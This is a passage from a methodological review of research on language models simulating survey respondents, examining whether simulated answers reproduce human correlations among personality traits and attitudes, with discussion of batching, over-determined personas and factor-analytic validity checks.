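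Missing individual variation is large enough to explain the rest. The regression's slope of 1.55 corresponds to a multiple correlation of about 0.65. If the variation that the 20 answers don't predict were unrelated across questionnaires, the correlations among predicted scores would be about 1/0.65² ≈ 2.4 times too strong. But some of that variation is probably shared. Losing a job, for example, probably raises both stress and anxiety, and predictions that leave out this shared effect are less strongly related. If such effects made up about 40% of a typical relation between two questionnaires, which is plausible, the slope would be 1.41. This is only an estimate, because language models don't combine answers exactly as a regression does.

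### Models that exaggerate more also predict better

*From Five Dimensions to Many* also found that models with steeper slopes predicted individuals' scores better. The relationship was almost perfectly linear (R² = 0.95). The paper concludes that exaggeration is "a core functional mechanism" of the models' reasoning.

There is a simpler explanation. Suppose two models make the same underlying predictions, but one also varies its answers in ways that have nothing to do with the person. This extra variation multiplies the correlation between its predictions and the Big Five by some factor below 1, and multiplies the correlation between its predictions and people's real scores by the same factor. The slope divided by the accuracy should then be about the same for every model, and it is:

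| Model | Accuracy (average correlation with real scores) | k | k divided by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.374 | 1.41 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.376 | 1.38 | 3.7 |
| GLM | 0.418 | 1.52 | 3.6 |
| Qwen | 0.432 | 1.56 | 3.6 |
| Claude | 0.442 | 1.62 | 3.7 |

So the models could differ mainly in how much irrelevant variation they add. Exaggerating relations need not help a model predict anything.

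The paper contrasts its results with those of *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025), in which models inferred people's personality traits from interviews. The paper says the inferred traits agreed poorly with people's own scores. It argues that such accuracy is a poor test because it depends on how strongly the known and unknown traits are related in reality. That is a good reason not to expect an accuracy of 1, but accuracy is still informative because researchers can compare it with the best anyone could achieve from the same information.

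Giving the models more information about each person also helps separate the two explanations of exaggeration. If the predictions lack individual variation, better information should restore some of it. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, did the reverse, predicting people's Big Five answers from other facts about them. They compared models given only demographic facts with models given either all available facts or only those most closely related to personality.

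The models' predictions were always too close to the average, but less so when the models had fuller information. Fuller information also made the relations between their trait scores and other questionnaires more like those found in people. Giving the models only the facts most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as giving them the full set, so relevance mattered more than quantity. We would expect these results if the models had been missing facts about individuals.

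However, Zhang and Ma found that on one of the two personality questionnaires they used, more than half of the questions were related to their trait significantly more or less strongly in the models' answers than in people's, often more strongly. Two sets of scores can thus have similar relations to other measures even when the individual questions differ in how strongly they relate to their traits.

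### What the models' reasoning reveals

Some of the models in *From Five Dimensions to Many* wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers had other models read this reasoning and list which of the 20 answers each prediction relied on. The researchers then compared these lists with the weights in a regression trained on the human data.

The models and the regression agreed almost perfectly on which of the five traits mattered, with an average correlation of 0.98. They agreed much less on which individual questions mattered, with a correlation of 0.21 (an earlier draft reported 0.62). The researchers conclude that the models reason from general concepts such as neuroticism and make little use of differences between questions about the same trait.

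Agreement on traits is fairly easy to reach. Each comparison involves only five numbers, neuroticism probably has the largest weight for most questionnaires about stress or anxiety, and the baseline that used only wording reached 0.79. The low agreement on questions may come from the regression rather than the models. When several questions measure the same trait, weight can shift from one to another with little effect on the regression's predictions, so the weights are partly arbitrary.

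The written reasoning may also not be what determined the answers. Researchers disagree about how faithfully such text reflects a model's actual computation, as the paper acknowledges. It therefore includes a more direct test. The models often summarised the person before answering, in one case as someone "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative, and relatively pessimistic". The researchers gave models only such a summary, without the 20 answers:

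| Model | Accuracy from answers | Accuracy from summary | Accuracy from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.374 | 0.345 | 0.389 |
| DeepSeek | 0.376 | 0.361 | 0.402 |
| GLM | 0.418 | 0.395 | 0.421 |
| Qwen | 0.432 | 0.399 | 0.435 |
| Claude | 0.442 | 0.403 | 0.445 |

A short character sketch retained most of the information the models could use. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that they normally rely on something similar.

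The paper also argues that the summaries contain "emergent" information, because models did better with both the summaries and the answers than with the answers alone. But a model wrote each summary from the same 20 answers, so the summary can't contain new facts about the person. It can only help a model use the facts already in the answers. For three of the five models, the gain from adding the summaries was just 0.003.

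### Attitudes that have nothing in common on their face

Questions about neuroticism and anxiety often sound alike, so political attitudes make it easier to separate a model's use of wording from its knowledge of people. In a survey of 376 Americans by Ma and Powell, those who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society (a correlation of 0.58), although nothing in the two statements connects guns with the climate.

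The survey contained 64 statements on a wide range of topics. For each pair of statements, Ma and Powell told GPT-4o how a person had answered one and asked it to predict the answer to the other. They did this for all five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and correlated the five given answers with the five predictions. They ran each pair in both directions, which took 20,160 prompts in total.

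GPT-4o's correlations agreed with the human ones at 0.77. The agreement was still 0.72 for pairs with dissimilar wording (a cosine below 0.20 between their embeddings), so similar wording can't explain that result.

But the strengths were badly wrong. The human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76 and most were weak, whereas GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. A model could produce a correlation of 1 in this test even if it knew that concern about the climate predicts views on guns only moderately well, because it is making a best guess from a single input.

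The figure of 0.77 is therefore mostly evidence about the direction of the relations. The human correlations were roughly normally distributed. If their average were zero, someone who knew the direction of every relation but nothing about its strength would reach an agreement of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. GPT-4o may have been able to predict strength to some degree, but its answers could provide little evidence of that.

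Ma and Powell also found signs that wording misled GPT-4o. After they converted both sets of correlations to ranks, GPT-4o overestimated 65% of the pairs that were less strongly related than their wording suggested and underestimated 71% of those that were more strongly related than suggested. However, any imperfect forecaster tends to overestimate relations selected for being weak and underestimate those selected for being strong. These percentages would be more informative next to the same figures for a forecaster that ignored wording.

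Their final study predicted real people's answers from three or eight of their other answers. Ma and Powell chose either the statements most similar in wording to the target, or dissimilar ones that were strongly correlated with it in the human data. They estimated the best achievable accuracy by training a *random forest*, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on the same answers. With eight known answers, the shares of exactly correct predictions were:

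| | From similar statements | From dissimilar statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 41.9% |
| Random forest | 49.6% | 45.5% |
| Chance | 29.4% | 29.4% |

GPT-4o and the random forest both did better with similar statements, because similar statements are more informative. GPT-4o used the information in dissimilar statements almost as well as the information in similar ones. With either kind, it achieved about 78% of the forest's improvement over chance. With three known answers, it achieved 77% from similar statements and 73% from dissimilar ones.

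For a minority of targets, the dissimilar statements were the better predictors. On these targets, with three known answers, switching from similar to dissimilar statements raised the forest's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points but GPT-4o's by only 0.8. With eight, the gains were 2.5 and 1.4 points. So GPT-4o probably did rely on wording to some extent. Ma and Powell had also already picked out the informative statements, so GPT-4o did not have to find them.

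### Inferring traits from posts and essays

The known facts about a person can come from their other writing as well as from questionnaires. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) introduced Chiron, which scores a person on 109 constructs from their posts, essays or survey answers. They built it by training an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on psychological data.

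To test the relations among Chiron's scores, they collected published correlations for 150 pairs of constructs, such as anxiety and depression, and took the median for each pair. They then had Chiron score three groups of people:

| Source | People | Pattern agreement | Matching signs | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 577 | 0.82 | 92% | 0.30 |
| Essays | 2,467 | 0.81 | 91% | 0.30 |
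| European Social Survey | 4,921 | 0.82 | 93% | 0.35 |

Ye and colleagues see the consistency across sources as evidence that Chiron preserves a coherent network of relations. But the errors are large, at 0.30 to 0.35. Chiron got most signs right, so most of the error must come from the strengths. Making relations too weak could explain most of this error only if the published correlations average at least about 0.30 to 0.35. Otherwise, Chiron made many of them too strong. Ye and colleagues don't report the error from predicting zero for every pair or how other models did on this test.

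Chiron's scores agreed only moderately with people's self-descriptions. The average correlation across five datasets was 0.39, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for three leading models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Despite this limited accuracy for individuals, Chiron's scores reproduced the relations among constructs well.

Part of the answer may lie in how Chiron produces its scores. It converts a person's records into a long list of numbers, z, which expresses how the person differs from the average. Each construct has its own direction, v, in the same space, and the score depends on how far z points in that direction:

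score = a(z · v) + b

where a and b are constants for the construct. If people's z varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two scores would be v₁ · v₂, the cosine of the angle between the two constructs' directions. It would be the same for any group of people and any kind of text. Real representations vary more in some directions than in others, so this is a simplification. But it means that training could have fixed many of the relations in advance, and the three similar results may reflect these fixed directions instead of what the people wrote.

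One of the demonstrations fits this explanation. Ye and colleagues took an invented person's notes and replaced three disorganised habits with organised ones, one at a time. The score for conscientiousness rose from −0.33 to 0.89, and the score for interest in orderly clerical work rose almost as much, from −0.37 to 0.81. Extraversion hardly changed. Chiron distinguished being organised from being sociable, but barely from being interested in clerical work. A useful control would run Chiron on text that reveals little about its writers, such as recipes. If the agreement with published correlations stayed near 0.8, the relations would be coming from Chiron and not from the people.

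### Knowledge of people or knowledge of stereotypes

These studies make some explanations unlikely. A model that ignored the person could not produce the right correlations with the known answers. Consistency within a conversation can't explain results from questions asked separately. Similar wording accounts for only part of the agreement.

Memorisation is harder to exclude, because a model could make these predictions from remembered relations without understanding why they hold. It would still have to apply those relations to a particular set of answers, so reciting a published correlation, such as the one between neuroticism and anxiety, would not be enough.

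A model could also rely on social stereotypes, which are shared beliefs about which traits go together in a type of person. Someone who pictures "a worrier" may assume that this person is also pessimistic, easily stressed and bad at coping. The summaries in *From Five Dimensions to Many* closely resemble such stereotypes. Similarly, an American who hears that a stranger wants action on climate change may imagine a typical Democrat and assume that the stranger holds the same opinions on other issues.

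Zhang and Ma describe the same problem for demographic facts. If researchers tell a model that someone is 65, it may answer as if that person were also retired, in poor health or on a certain income. Chiron may have acquired stereotypes more directly, because one language model generated many of its training stories and another rated how strongly each story expressed a trait.

A model can pass a relational test by relying on stereotypes, because they are often right about the direction of the relation between two traits. The lay people in Schoenegger and colleagues' study did well without specialist knowledge. None of the studies in this section gave lay people the model's task, such as predicting how a stranger would fill in a resilience questionnaire after seeing 20 of that person's other answers.

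Stereotypes can exaggerate the relations between traits by turning tendencies into rules, but exaggeration alone doesn't show that a model relies on them. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, a regression trained only on the participants' own data had a slope of 1.55, and the five models with detailed results had slopes from 1.38 to 1.62. On average, the models exaggerated no more than the regression. Stereotypes could still distort particular relations, which an average slope would not show, so a comparison with a regression should also cover each correlation separately.

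It would also help to choose relations that popular belief gets wrong, or that differ between populations. *From Five Dimensions to Many* lists as a limitation that all its participants came from one country. If two traits were closely related in China but not in Brazil, a model that understood the difference should predict a strong relation for the first group and a weak one for the second. A model that applied the same stereotype of "a worrier" to everyone would predict the same relation for both.

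## Correlations among respondents simulated from demographic profiles

Most simulated surveys tell the model much less about each person than 20 of their answers would. The model receives a profile, such as "a 47-year-old woman in a small Polish town with 14 years of education", and answers as that person. Researchers repeat this for thousands of profiles, often copied from real survey participants, and analyse the answers as if people had given them. If the profiles contain no opinions, every relation between two opinions has to come from the model.

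Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced this method, *silicon sampling*, in 2023 and proposed four criteria for judging it. One of them, *pattern correspondence*, requires simulated answers to show the same relations among attitudes, behaviour and demographic facts as a comparable human sample. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues showed that a simulated sample can fail this criterion while its averages look plausible. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, an early model, take the role of each of 7,530 participants in a large American election survey and rate that person's feelings towards various social groups. For every group, the model's average rating was within one standard deviation of the human average. But in regressions relating the ratings to the participants' characteristics, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign.

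### How tightly opinions hang together

Political scientists call the tendency of one opinion to predict another *constraint*. If constraint is high, someone's view on gun control is a good guide to their view on immigration. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Christopher Barrie and Roberto Cerina measured constraint in 28 language models. The models simulated respondents from demographic profiles and answered 52 attitude questions. Barrie and Cerina compared the results with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults.

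Survey questions usually offer only a few possible answers, so they estimated *polychoric* correlations. These assume that each answer option covers a range of an underlying opinion, and that these opinions are normally distributed. The polychoric correlation is the correlation between two underlying opinions that best accounts for the observed answers.

One of their two measures of constraint was the first principal component's share of the variance. The other, *effective dependence*, uses the determinant of the correlation matrix, |R|. The determinant is 1 if no variables are correlated and 0 if at least one can be predicted perfectly from the others. One standard version of the measure is

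effective dependence = 1 − |R|^(1/(p − 1))

where p is the number of variables. With two variables, it equals r².

The two measures can disagree. The table uses the earlier example of anxiety, loneliness, resilience and curiosity, and adds an imaginary population in which the four variables form two unrelated pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair.

| | First-component share | Effective dependence |
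|---|---|---|
| Human correlations | 48% | 0.18 |
| All correlations multiplied by 1.4 | 58% | 0.37 |
| Two unrelated pairs | 48% | 0.67 |

The first-component share can't distinguish the loosely related human variables from the two tight pairs, because it registers only the largest dimension.

Barrie and Cerina found substantially more constraint among the simulated respondents than among real ones. After they accounted for the demographic traits in the profiles, constraint fell far more for the models than for people. The models' patterns depended much more on these traits than those of real people, who still differ in patterned ways when they share the same age, sex and education.

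They also took the main dimensions of opinion in the human data and measured how much the simulated answers varied along each. The leading dimension was too prominent, and some of the smaller ones were missing. If the leading dimension were left versus right, for instance, a smaller one might separate economic issues from moral ones. Without it, a simulated public would have too few people who want higher taxes on the rich and oppose abortion.

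Weakening all the correlations equally would not restore a missing dimension. Multiplying every correlation by α turns the matrix R into αR + (1 − α)I, where I is the identity matrix. This new matrix has the same principal components as R, and only their shares of the variance change.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested three families of models on three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated respondents as among people, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as in people's.

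### One respondent or ten per request

Some of the exaggeration comes from how researchers collect the data. To save time and money, they often have a model answer for dozens of people in a single response, so the earlier respondents' answers are in its context while it writes the later ones. Robinson tested the effect of this batching with 2,000 profiles from the European Social Survey, 100 from each of 20 countries. The profiles included education, marital status and whether the person had voted, among other facts. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and the older Llama-3.3-70B, predicted 19 other variables for each person, including income, happiness and trust in various institutions. Each model made its predictions twice, once with one person per request and once with ten, using the same profiles, questions and examples of real respondents.

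The correlations are within countries. Robinson first subtracted each country's average from every variable, so that income and trust would not correlate merely because some countries are both richer and more trusting.

| | Qwen, one | Qwen, ten | Llama, one | Llama, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.183 | 0.278 | 0.187 | 0.415 |
| Average strength (human: 0.193) | 0.360 | 0.459 | 0.355 | 0.596 |

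The human correlations had an average absolute value of 0.193, so predicting zero for every pair would give an average error of 0.193. The models barely beat that prediction when each request simulated one person, and did much worse when each simulated ten. By comparison, the correlations in the real answers of the 2,000 people whose profiles Robinson used differed from those in a separate human sample by only 0.018 on average, a tenth of the models' smallest error.

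Yet the ten-person data put the correlations in nearly the right order. Their rank correlation with the human correlations was 0.864 for Qwen and 0.866 for Llama. After Robinson multiplied each model's correlations by the single number that fit best, the error was about 0.10 for both models, whether they had answered for one person or ten. A test that checks only the order of the correlations would therefore not detect the errors in their size.

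The order may also have been fairly easy to get right. Six of the 19 variables are about trust in institutions, such as the police, the courts and parliament, and people who trust one institution tend to trust others. A model could get much of the order right just by knowing this. An error of 0.10 is still about half the error from predicting zero, so exaggeration was not the only mistake.

A newer model still exaggerated the correlations, but by less. In a separate comparison, Robinson had four models each answer for 10,000 people from the European Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had a mean absolute error of 0.278, compared with 0.410 to 0.413 for three open models. Its median correlation strength was 0.476, compared with 0.127 for humans. Claude answered for 50 people per request and the others for 20, so the comparison probably isn't biased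 in Claude's favor.

Robinson also ran Claude with one person per request, though on different profiles. The table shows how strongly trust in the police correlated with three other variables:

| | Income | Happiness | Satisfaction with democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.063 | 0.206 | 0.379 |
| Claude, one per request | 0.259 | 0.377 | 0.602 |
| Claude, 50 per request | 0.371 | 0.494 | 0.661 |

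All three rows have the same order. Asking Claude for one person at a time brought its results closer to the human figures, but its correlation between income and trust was still about four times as strong as the human one.

### Relations within and between profiles

Exaggerated correlations can arise in two ways, which we can separate by extending the earlier formula for questions asked in separate conversations. With D standing for the profile,

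cov(X, Y) = cov(E[X | D], E[Y | D]) + E[cov(X, Y | D)]

The first term reflects differences between profiles. If a model simulates educated people as both richer and more trusting, income and trust will be related even if they are unrelated among people with the same education. The second term is the relation that remains among people with identical profiles. This term is zero when the model answers each question without its other answers in context, but can be large when the model writes the answers together.

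Robinson estimated how much the second term contributed to the three relations with trust in the police. For Claude, it contributed 17% for income, 22% for happiness and 30% for satisfaction with democracy. For Llama, it contributed between 85% and 89% for all three. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes that respondents are independent, and those who share a request are not, but the difference between the models is large. Most of Claude's relations came from what it assumed about different kinds of people. Llama seems to have made some respondents generally content and trusting and others generally discontented and distrustful, even when their profiles were the same.

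Another of Robinson's experiments shows that a model can pick up a relation from the answers it is given. The model received ten identical profiles, with answers for the first nine, and answered for the tenth. In the health version, the nine people had body mass indexes from 20 to 36 and sat for 120 to 600 minutes a day. Only the pairing of these numbers changed, so that the heaviest people sat the most in some cases and the least in others. Robinson repeated this with the nine people in different orders and correlated the two answers across all the tenth respondents. A second version used trust in parliament and trust in the courts.

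| | Nine people show a positive relation | Nine people show a negative relation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, health | 0.963 | −0.670 |
| Qwen, trust | 0.985 | −0.647 |
| Llama, health | 0.837 | −0.329 |
| Llama, trust | 0.725 | 0.041 |

Following the examples can be reasonable. If the answers of nine real people with the same profile fit a pattern perfectly, we would expect the tenth person's answers to fit it too. But in an ordinary request to simulate ten people, the model has invented the earlier respondents, so if it followed their pattern it would be treating its own guesses as data.

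But that can't be the full explanation. In another test on health data, Robinson hid the earlier answers from Qwen while it answered for a later person. When there was only one earlier respondent, hiding that person's answers cut the error from 0.324 to 0.213, even though one person's answers can't show a correlation. Robinson doesn't establish how the model uses the earlier answers.

These results are a reason to request one respondent at a time when testing a model's understanding, because otherwise the score depends partly on what the model wrote for previous respondents.

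### Weaker correlations are not always better ones

If simulated correlations are too strong, they can be weakened. Robinson adjusted the ten-person data to make their correlations more like those in the one-person data, without using any human answers. One version set a separate target for each pair of variables, and a simpler one multiplied all the correlations by the same number.

| European Social Survey | Qwen | Llama |
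|---|---|---|
| Error before the adjustment | 0.286 | 0.417 |
| Separate target for each pair | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| One multiplier for all pairs | 0.156 | 0.129 |

The single multiplier produced nearly all of the improvement, so most of the gain came from weakening all the correlations rather than from learning which ones were wrong.

At the same time, the marginal distributions got worse. Robinson measured how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution of each variable. With a separate target for each pair, this distance rose from 0.52 to 0.60 human standard deviations for Qwen and from 0.49 to 0.66 for Llama. The adjustment took its distributions from the one-person data, which matched the human distributions less closely than the ten-person data did. A researcher choosing between one and ten people per request therefore faces a trade-off between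 accurate correlations and accurate distributions.

The trade-off can be avoided. When Robinson kept all the ten-person values and changed only which respondent received each one, every distribution stayed the same and the correlation error still fell in 17 of 18 runs. But reducing the correlation error did not always make regression results more accurate. In data on the income and working hours of employed people in Massachusetts, the original adjustment cut Qwen's correlation error from 0.226 to 0.077 but raised the error in its regression coefficients from 0.032 to 0.124. The Massachusetts results were the least reliable part of the study because too many of the ten-person requests produced invalid data.

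Other common remedies make the answers more random. Bang and colleagues tested raising a model's temperature, which makes its word choice more random, telling it to be diverse, and giving each respondent a life story. All three weakened the correlations. But with Qwen, test-retest reliability, meaning how well answers to the same question on different occasions agree, fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. When the researchers made the answers consistent again, the correlations fitted the human ones less well.

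Suppose a model's underlying opinions are correlated twice as strongly as people's, but randomness halves the reliability of every answer. By Spearman's formula for attenuation, the observed correlations will match people's exactly, even though the underlying correlations are wrong by a factor of two and the simulated respondents answer inconsistently. A relational test should therefore report the reliability of the simulated answers as well as their correlations.

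Bang and colleagues instead give each respondent lasting differences from other people with the same profile. Their method assigns everyone a level of political engagement, a set of priorities among values, and positions on issues that depart from the party line, with larger departures for less engaged people. They also adjust the answers to match the survey's results overall and by party. At the human level of reliability, their method had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of model and survey they compared.

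This is good evidence that missing individual variation is a large part of the problem, but weaker evidence about what the models know, because the researchers supplied much of that variation themselves. Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, had also looked for information to add to the profiles, because role-playing from demographic facts often failed to make models' answers more human-like. They used a network of beliefs on 64 topics, estimated from a human survey.

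### Relations that are too weak

Simulated answers can also be too weakly related to facts that the model was not given. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. All the authors work for Artificial Societies, a London company that researches simulated survey populations. Their commercial interest in the method makes their many unfavourable results more credible than favourable ones would have been. They ran eleven kinds of test on nine recent models, using data from twenty human sources.

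In one panel of Americans who had taken a numeracy test, people's choices in a well-known pair of gambles correlated with their numeracy at about 0.28. When GPT-5.6 Sol simulated each person's choices from their demographic profile, the correlation was only about 0.11.

The best-guess account of exaggeration also predicts this. The numeracy scores were not in the profiles, so the simulated choices could be related to them only through profile facts such as education. If the profile accounts for 10% of the variation in numeracy, answers based only on the profile can be expected to correlate with numeracy at no more than √0.10 ≈ 0.32, and they would reach that limit only if they depended on the same facts in the same way. Missing information about individuals can therefore make relations too strong among the simulated answers and too weak between those answers and anything left out of the profiles.

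The gamble was one of the worse cases. The error in such correlations averaged 0.08 to 0.10 across all the questions and outside measures the researchers could compare.

Chidichimo and colleagues also compared the models in the benchmark with two statistical procedures that use no language model, which helps in interpreting errors in the relations among the Big Five personality traits. One procedure drew each answer at random from the human answers to that question, ignoring the answers to other questions. The other, a *Gaussian copula*, also drew from the human answers but approximately reproduced the correlations between questions. Both matched how often people chose each answer, but the average error in the correlations between traits was 0.170 for the first procedure and 0.040 for the copula.

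A simulation that ignores every relation between answers therefore gets an error of about 0.17. Chidichimo and colleagues report that the language models often altered the relations between traits. The copula did well because it was fitted to human correlations, but it has no concept of extraversion or any other trait. So even a very low error is weak evidence of understanding if researchers fitted the simulation to the same kind of data.

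### Is it a failure to be cleaner than people?

Simulated respondents often have stronger correlations, fewer dimensions and more reliable scales than real ones. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, argue that researchers should treat "a structure cleaner than human data as a failure", though a psychologist might welcome the same pattern in human data. Four of them work for Artificial Societies. They want researchers to set an acceptable range around the human result before looking at the simulated one, and to reject a simulation that falls above or below it.

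Their reason is that people's inconsistency is part of what a survey measures. They cite an experiment in which people rated their life in general and one part of it. The ratings correlated at about 0.32 or 0.67, depending on which question came first. A simulation that gave the same correlation in both orders would miss this effect, which a survey designer needs to know about, even though it might look more dependable than people.

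This view seems right for anyone who wants to replace a human sample. Exaggerated correlations lead to bad decisions even when their order is correct. For example, the number of people needed to detect a correlation is roughly proportional to 1/r². Qwen's correlations averaged 0.36 when it simulated one person per request, compared with 0.19 in people, so a researcher who planned a typical study from the simulated data would recruit about a third as many people as necessary. Missing dimensions also hide people with unusual combinations of opinions, who may be the people a campaign or company most wants to find.

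Whether a simulation's correlations are too clean depends on its use. Kutzner and colleagues require a human-like structure when simulated people stand in for real ones in a comparison of groups or experimental conditions, but not when researchers only want to generate hypotheses or check the wording of questions. For simulations meant to predict what people will do, they want evidence about actual behaviour, and they expect the match in structure to be at most weakly related to how well a simulation predicts that behaviour.

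The rule is too strict for testing understanding, because simulated data can be too clean for several reasons. A model may leave out careless errors, as *From Five Dimensions to Many* proposes. It may lack information about an individual and give the typical answer for the profile. Or it may overestimate how much age, education and party determine people's opinions. Only the last is a mistake about how people's traits and opinions are related.

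By this standard, Barrie and Cerina's results are ambiguous. A regression fitted to human data to predict all 52 attitudes from demographics would reproduce all three of their main findings, even though it has the relation between demographics and attitudes right. It gives everyone with the same profile the same answers, so constraint is too high and disappears once we account for the profile, and dimensions of opinion that demographics don't predict are missing. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* is strong evidence against replacing a survey with simulated respondents, but it doesn't show that the models are wrong about how demographics and opinions are related.

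Some results on well-being fit the same account. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that models understated how much well-being differs between people but largely preserved how it varies with socioeconomic position.

### Over-determined personas

Researchers can check whether a model has the relations wrong by comparing its answers with the best prediction from the same profile. Suchecki and Florès did this for Gemini and GPT-5-mini in the study described earlier, which used profiles containing demographic facts and 21 personal values, such as caring for nature or following rules. They call the models' answers *over-determined* because the profile determines them far more than it determines real people's answers.

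Part of their evidence concerns the amount of variation. They expressed it as a share of the total variation in people's answers to the same question:

| | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation the profile explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variation it does not explain | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

If the models had given the best prediction for each profile, the first row would be 0.192 for all three. Instead, the models made people with different profiles differ far too much. The most extreme case was a question about whether obedience is among the most important values for children to learn, where the variation due to the profile alone was 1.22 for both models, more than all the variation among real people.

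Leaving out careless errors or unknown circumstances can't explain this, because it would reduce the variation that the profile doesn't explain without increasing the variation that it does explain. It could at most account for the low figures in the second row.

Interest in politics was an exception in the other direction. Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80% of the profiles and GPT-5-mini for 89%, but only 33% of people gave that answer. The models' answers therefore had little variation for the profile to explain.

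The models' answers also depended on the wrong parts of the profile. Their correlation with the best prediction was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini. Squaring these gives the share of variation in the models' answers that the best prediction accounts for, about 35% and 30%. The whole profile, as noted earlier, accounts for 70% and 73%. So at least half of the variation that the models derived from the profile did not match how real people's answers vary with it.

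This helps explain why the models predicted individuals poorly. The best prediction correlated with people's real answers at 0.44. If the models' answers contained no information about a person beyond what that prediction captures, their correlations with the real answers should be about 0.44 × 0.59 = 0.26 and 0.44 × 0.55 = 0.24. The actual correlations were 0.28 and 0.26.

Suchecki and Florès traced many of the errors to attributes that resemble the question. The table shows how much of the predictable variation came from the value closest in meaning to the question, and how much came from the person's country:

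| | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling responsible for reducing climate change: share from "caring for nature" | 25% | 54% | 62% |
| Wanting smaller income differences: share from "equal treatment" | 14% | 48% | 67% |
| Average over all 15 questions: share from country | 32% | 14% | 9% |

Country was the strongest predictor of people's answers to both questions. Nothing in the wording connects living in a particular country with support for redistribution, so using a person's country well requires some knowledge of the countries. The models relied more on connections present in the wording.

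The layout of the prompt may have made this worse, because the values always came last in the profile, directly before the question. The researchers did not try another order. Repeating the study with the country listed last could show whether the models then gave it more weight. When the researchers withheld the three most influential attributes for each question, the variation that GPT-5-mini derived from the profile fell by about half. When they removed only the most influential attribute, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

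## Convergent and discriminant validity in simulated questionnaire data

If a model exaggerates how closely people's answers are related, a questionnaire may stop measuring the separate constructs it was designed for. Scales for anxiety and loneliness could both end up measuring how miserable the model makes each simulated person. Campbell and Fiske looked for this kind of problem by comparing correlations in a table. Researchers now mostly use factor analysis, which makes similar comparisons with a statistical model.

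### Confirmatory factor analysis

*Confirmatory factor analysis* tests whether a set of answers fits a structure that the researcher has specified in advance:

1. The researcher assigns each item to a factor, which is a latent variable such as anxiety. The factors may correlate with each other.
2. A computer estimates each item's *loading*, meaning its correlation with its factor, and the correlations between factors. Together these imply a correlation for every pair of items. As in the earlier example with anxiety, two items with loadings of 0.7 on the same factor should correlate at 0.49. If they belong to different factors that correlate at 0.5, they should correlate at 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.25.
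3. The researcher compares the implied correlations with the actual ones.

Three indices summarise the comparison. The SRMR is roughly the typical gap between implied and actual correlations, and researchers usually want it below 0.08. The other two use χ², a measure of total misfit that grows with the sample size N:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df(N − 1)))

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here df is the number of correlations minus the number of estimated loadings and factor correlations, and χ²₀ and df₀ are the values for a model in which no items correlate. Common standards are an RMSEA below 0.05 or 0.06 and a CFI above 0.90 or 0.95.

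Fit indices such as RMSEA can mislead when correlations are very strong. For a single pair of items, a gap between correlations of 0.8 and 0.9 adds about 14 times as much to χ² as a gap between 0.3 and 0.4. Simulated answers with stronger correlations can therefore have a worse RMSEA than human answers even if the gaps are no larger.

In *exploratory factor analysis*, the computer finds which items group together, without the researcher assigning them to factors. The researcher then checks whether the groups match the theory.

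### Excellent reliability from merged scales

Suppose a questionnaire has four items on anxiety and four on loneliness. In the invented data below, the simulated respondents' answers to all eight items correlate equally strongly with one another, so the items form a single scale instead of two.

| | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between items on the same scale | 0.50 | 0.70 |
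| Correlation between items on different scales | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Loading of each item | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Average variance extracted | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| HTMT | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The *average variance extracted* is the average squared loading, or the share of variation in the items that their factor accounts for. Researchers usually want at least 0.50. The simulated data look better than the human data on this measure, on alpha, and on the loadings. All three are evidence of convergent validity, and none depends on how a scale relates to other scales.

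The merger shows up in HTMT, short for heterotrait-monotrait ratio:

HTMT = b / √(w₁w₂)

where b is the average correlation between items on different scales, and w₁ and w₂ are the average correlations within each scale. A value near 1 means that items on different scales are as closely related as items on the same one. A common limit is 0.85. For example, *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a survey about using AI for emotional support, found ratios from 0.61 to 0.82. Trust and privacy had the highest.

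An older test, the *Fornell–Larcker criterion*, requires the square root of each construct's average variance extracted to exceed its correlations with the other constructs. The simulated data fail this test too, since the square root is 0.84 and the correlation between the two factors is 1.

Chidichimo and colleagues also warn that unusually high reliability can come from answers that are too similar. Their benchmark counts it as an error if constructs are too closely related or too distinct compared with the human data.

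### Measurement invariance

Even if the same factor model fits both groups, the questionnaire may not measure the same thing in people and in simulated respondents. To check this, researchers test *measurement invariance*. They describe each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × factor + error

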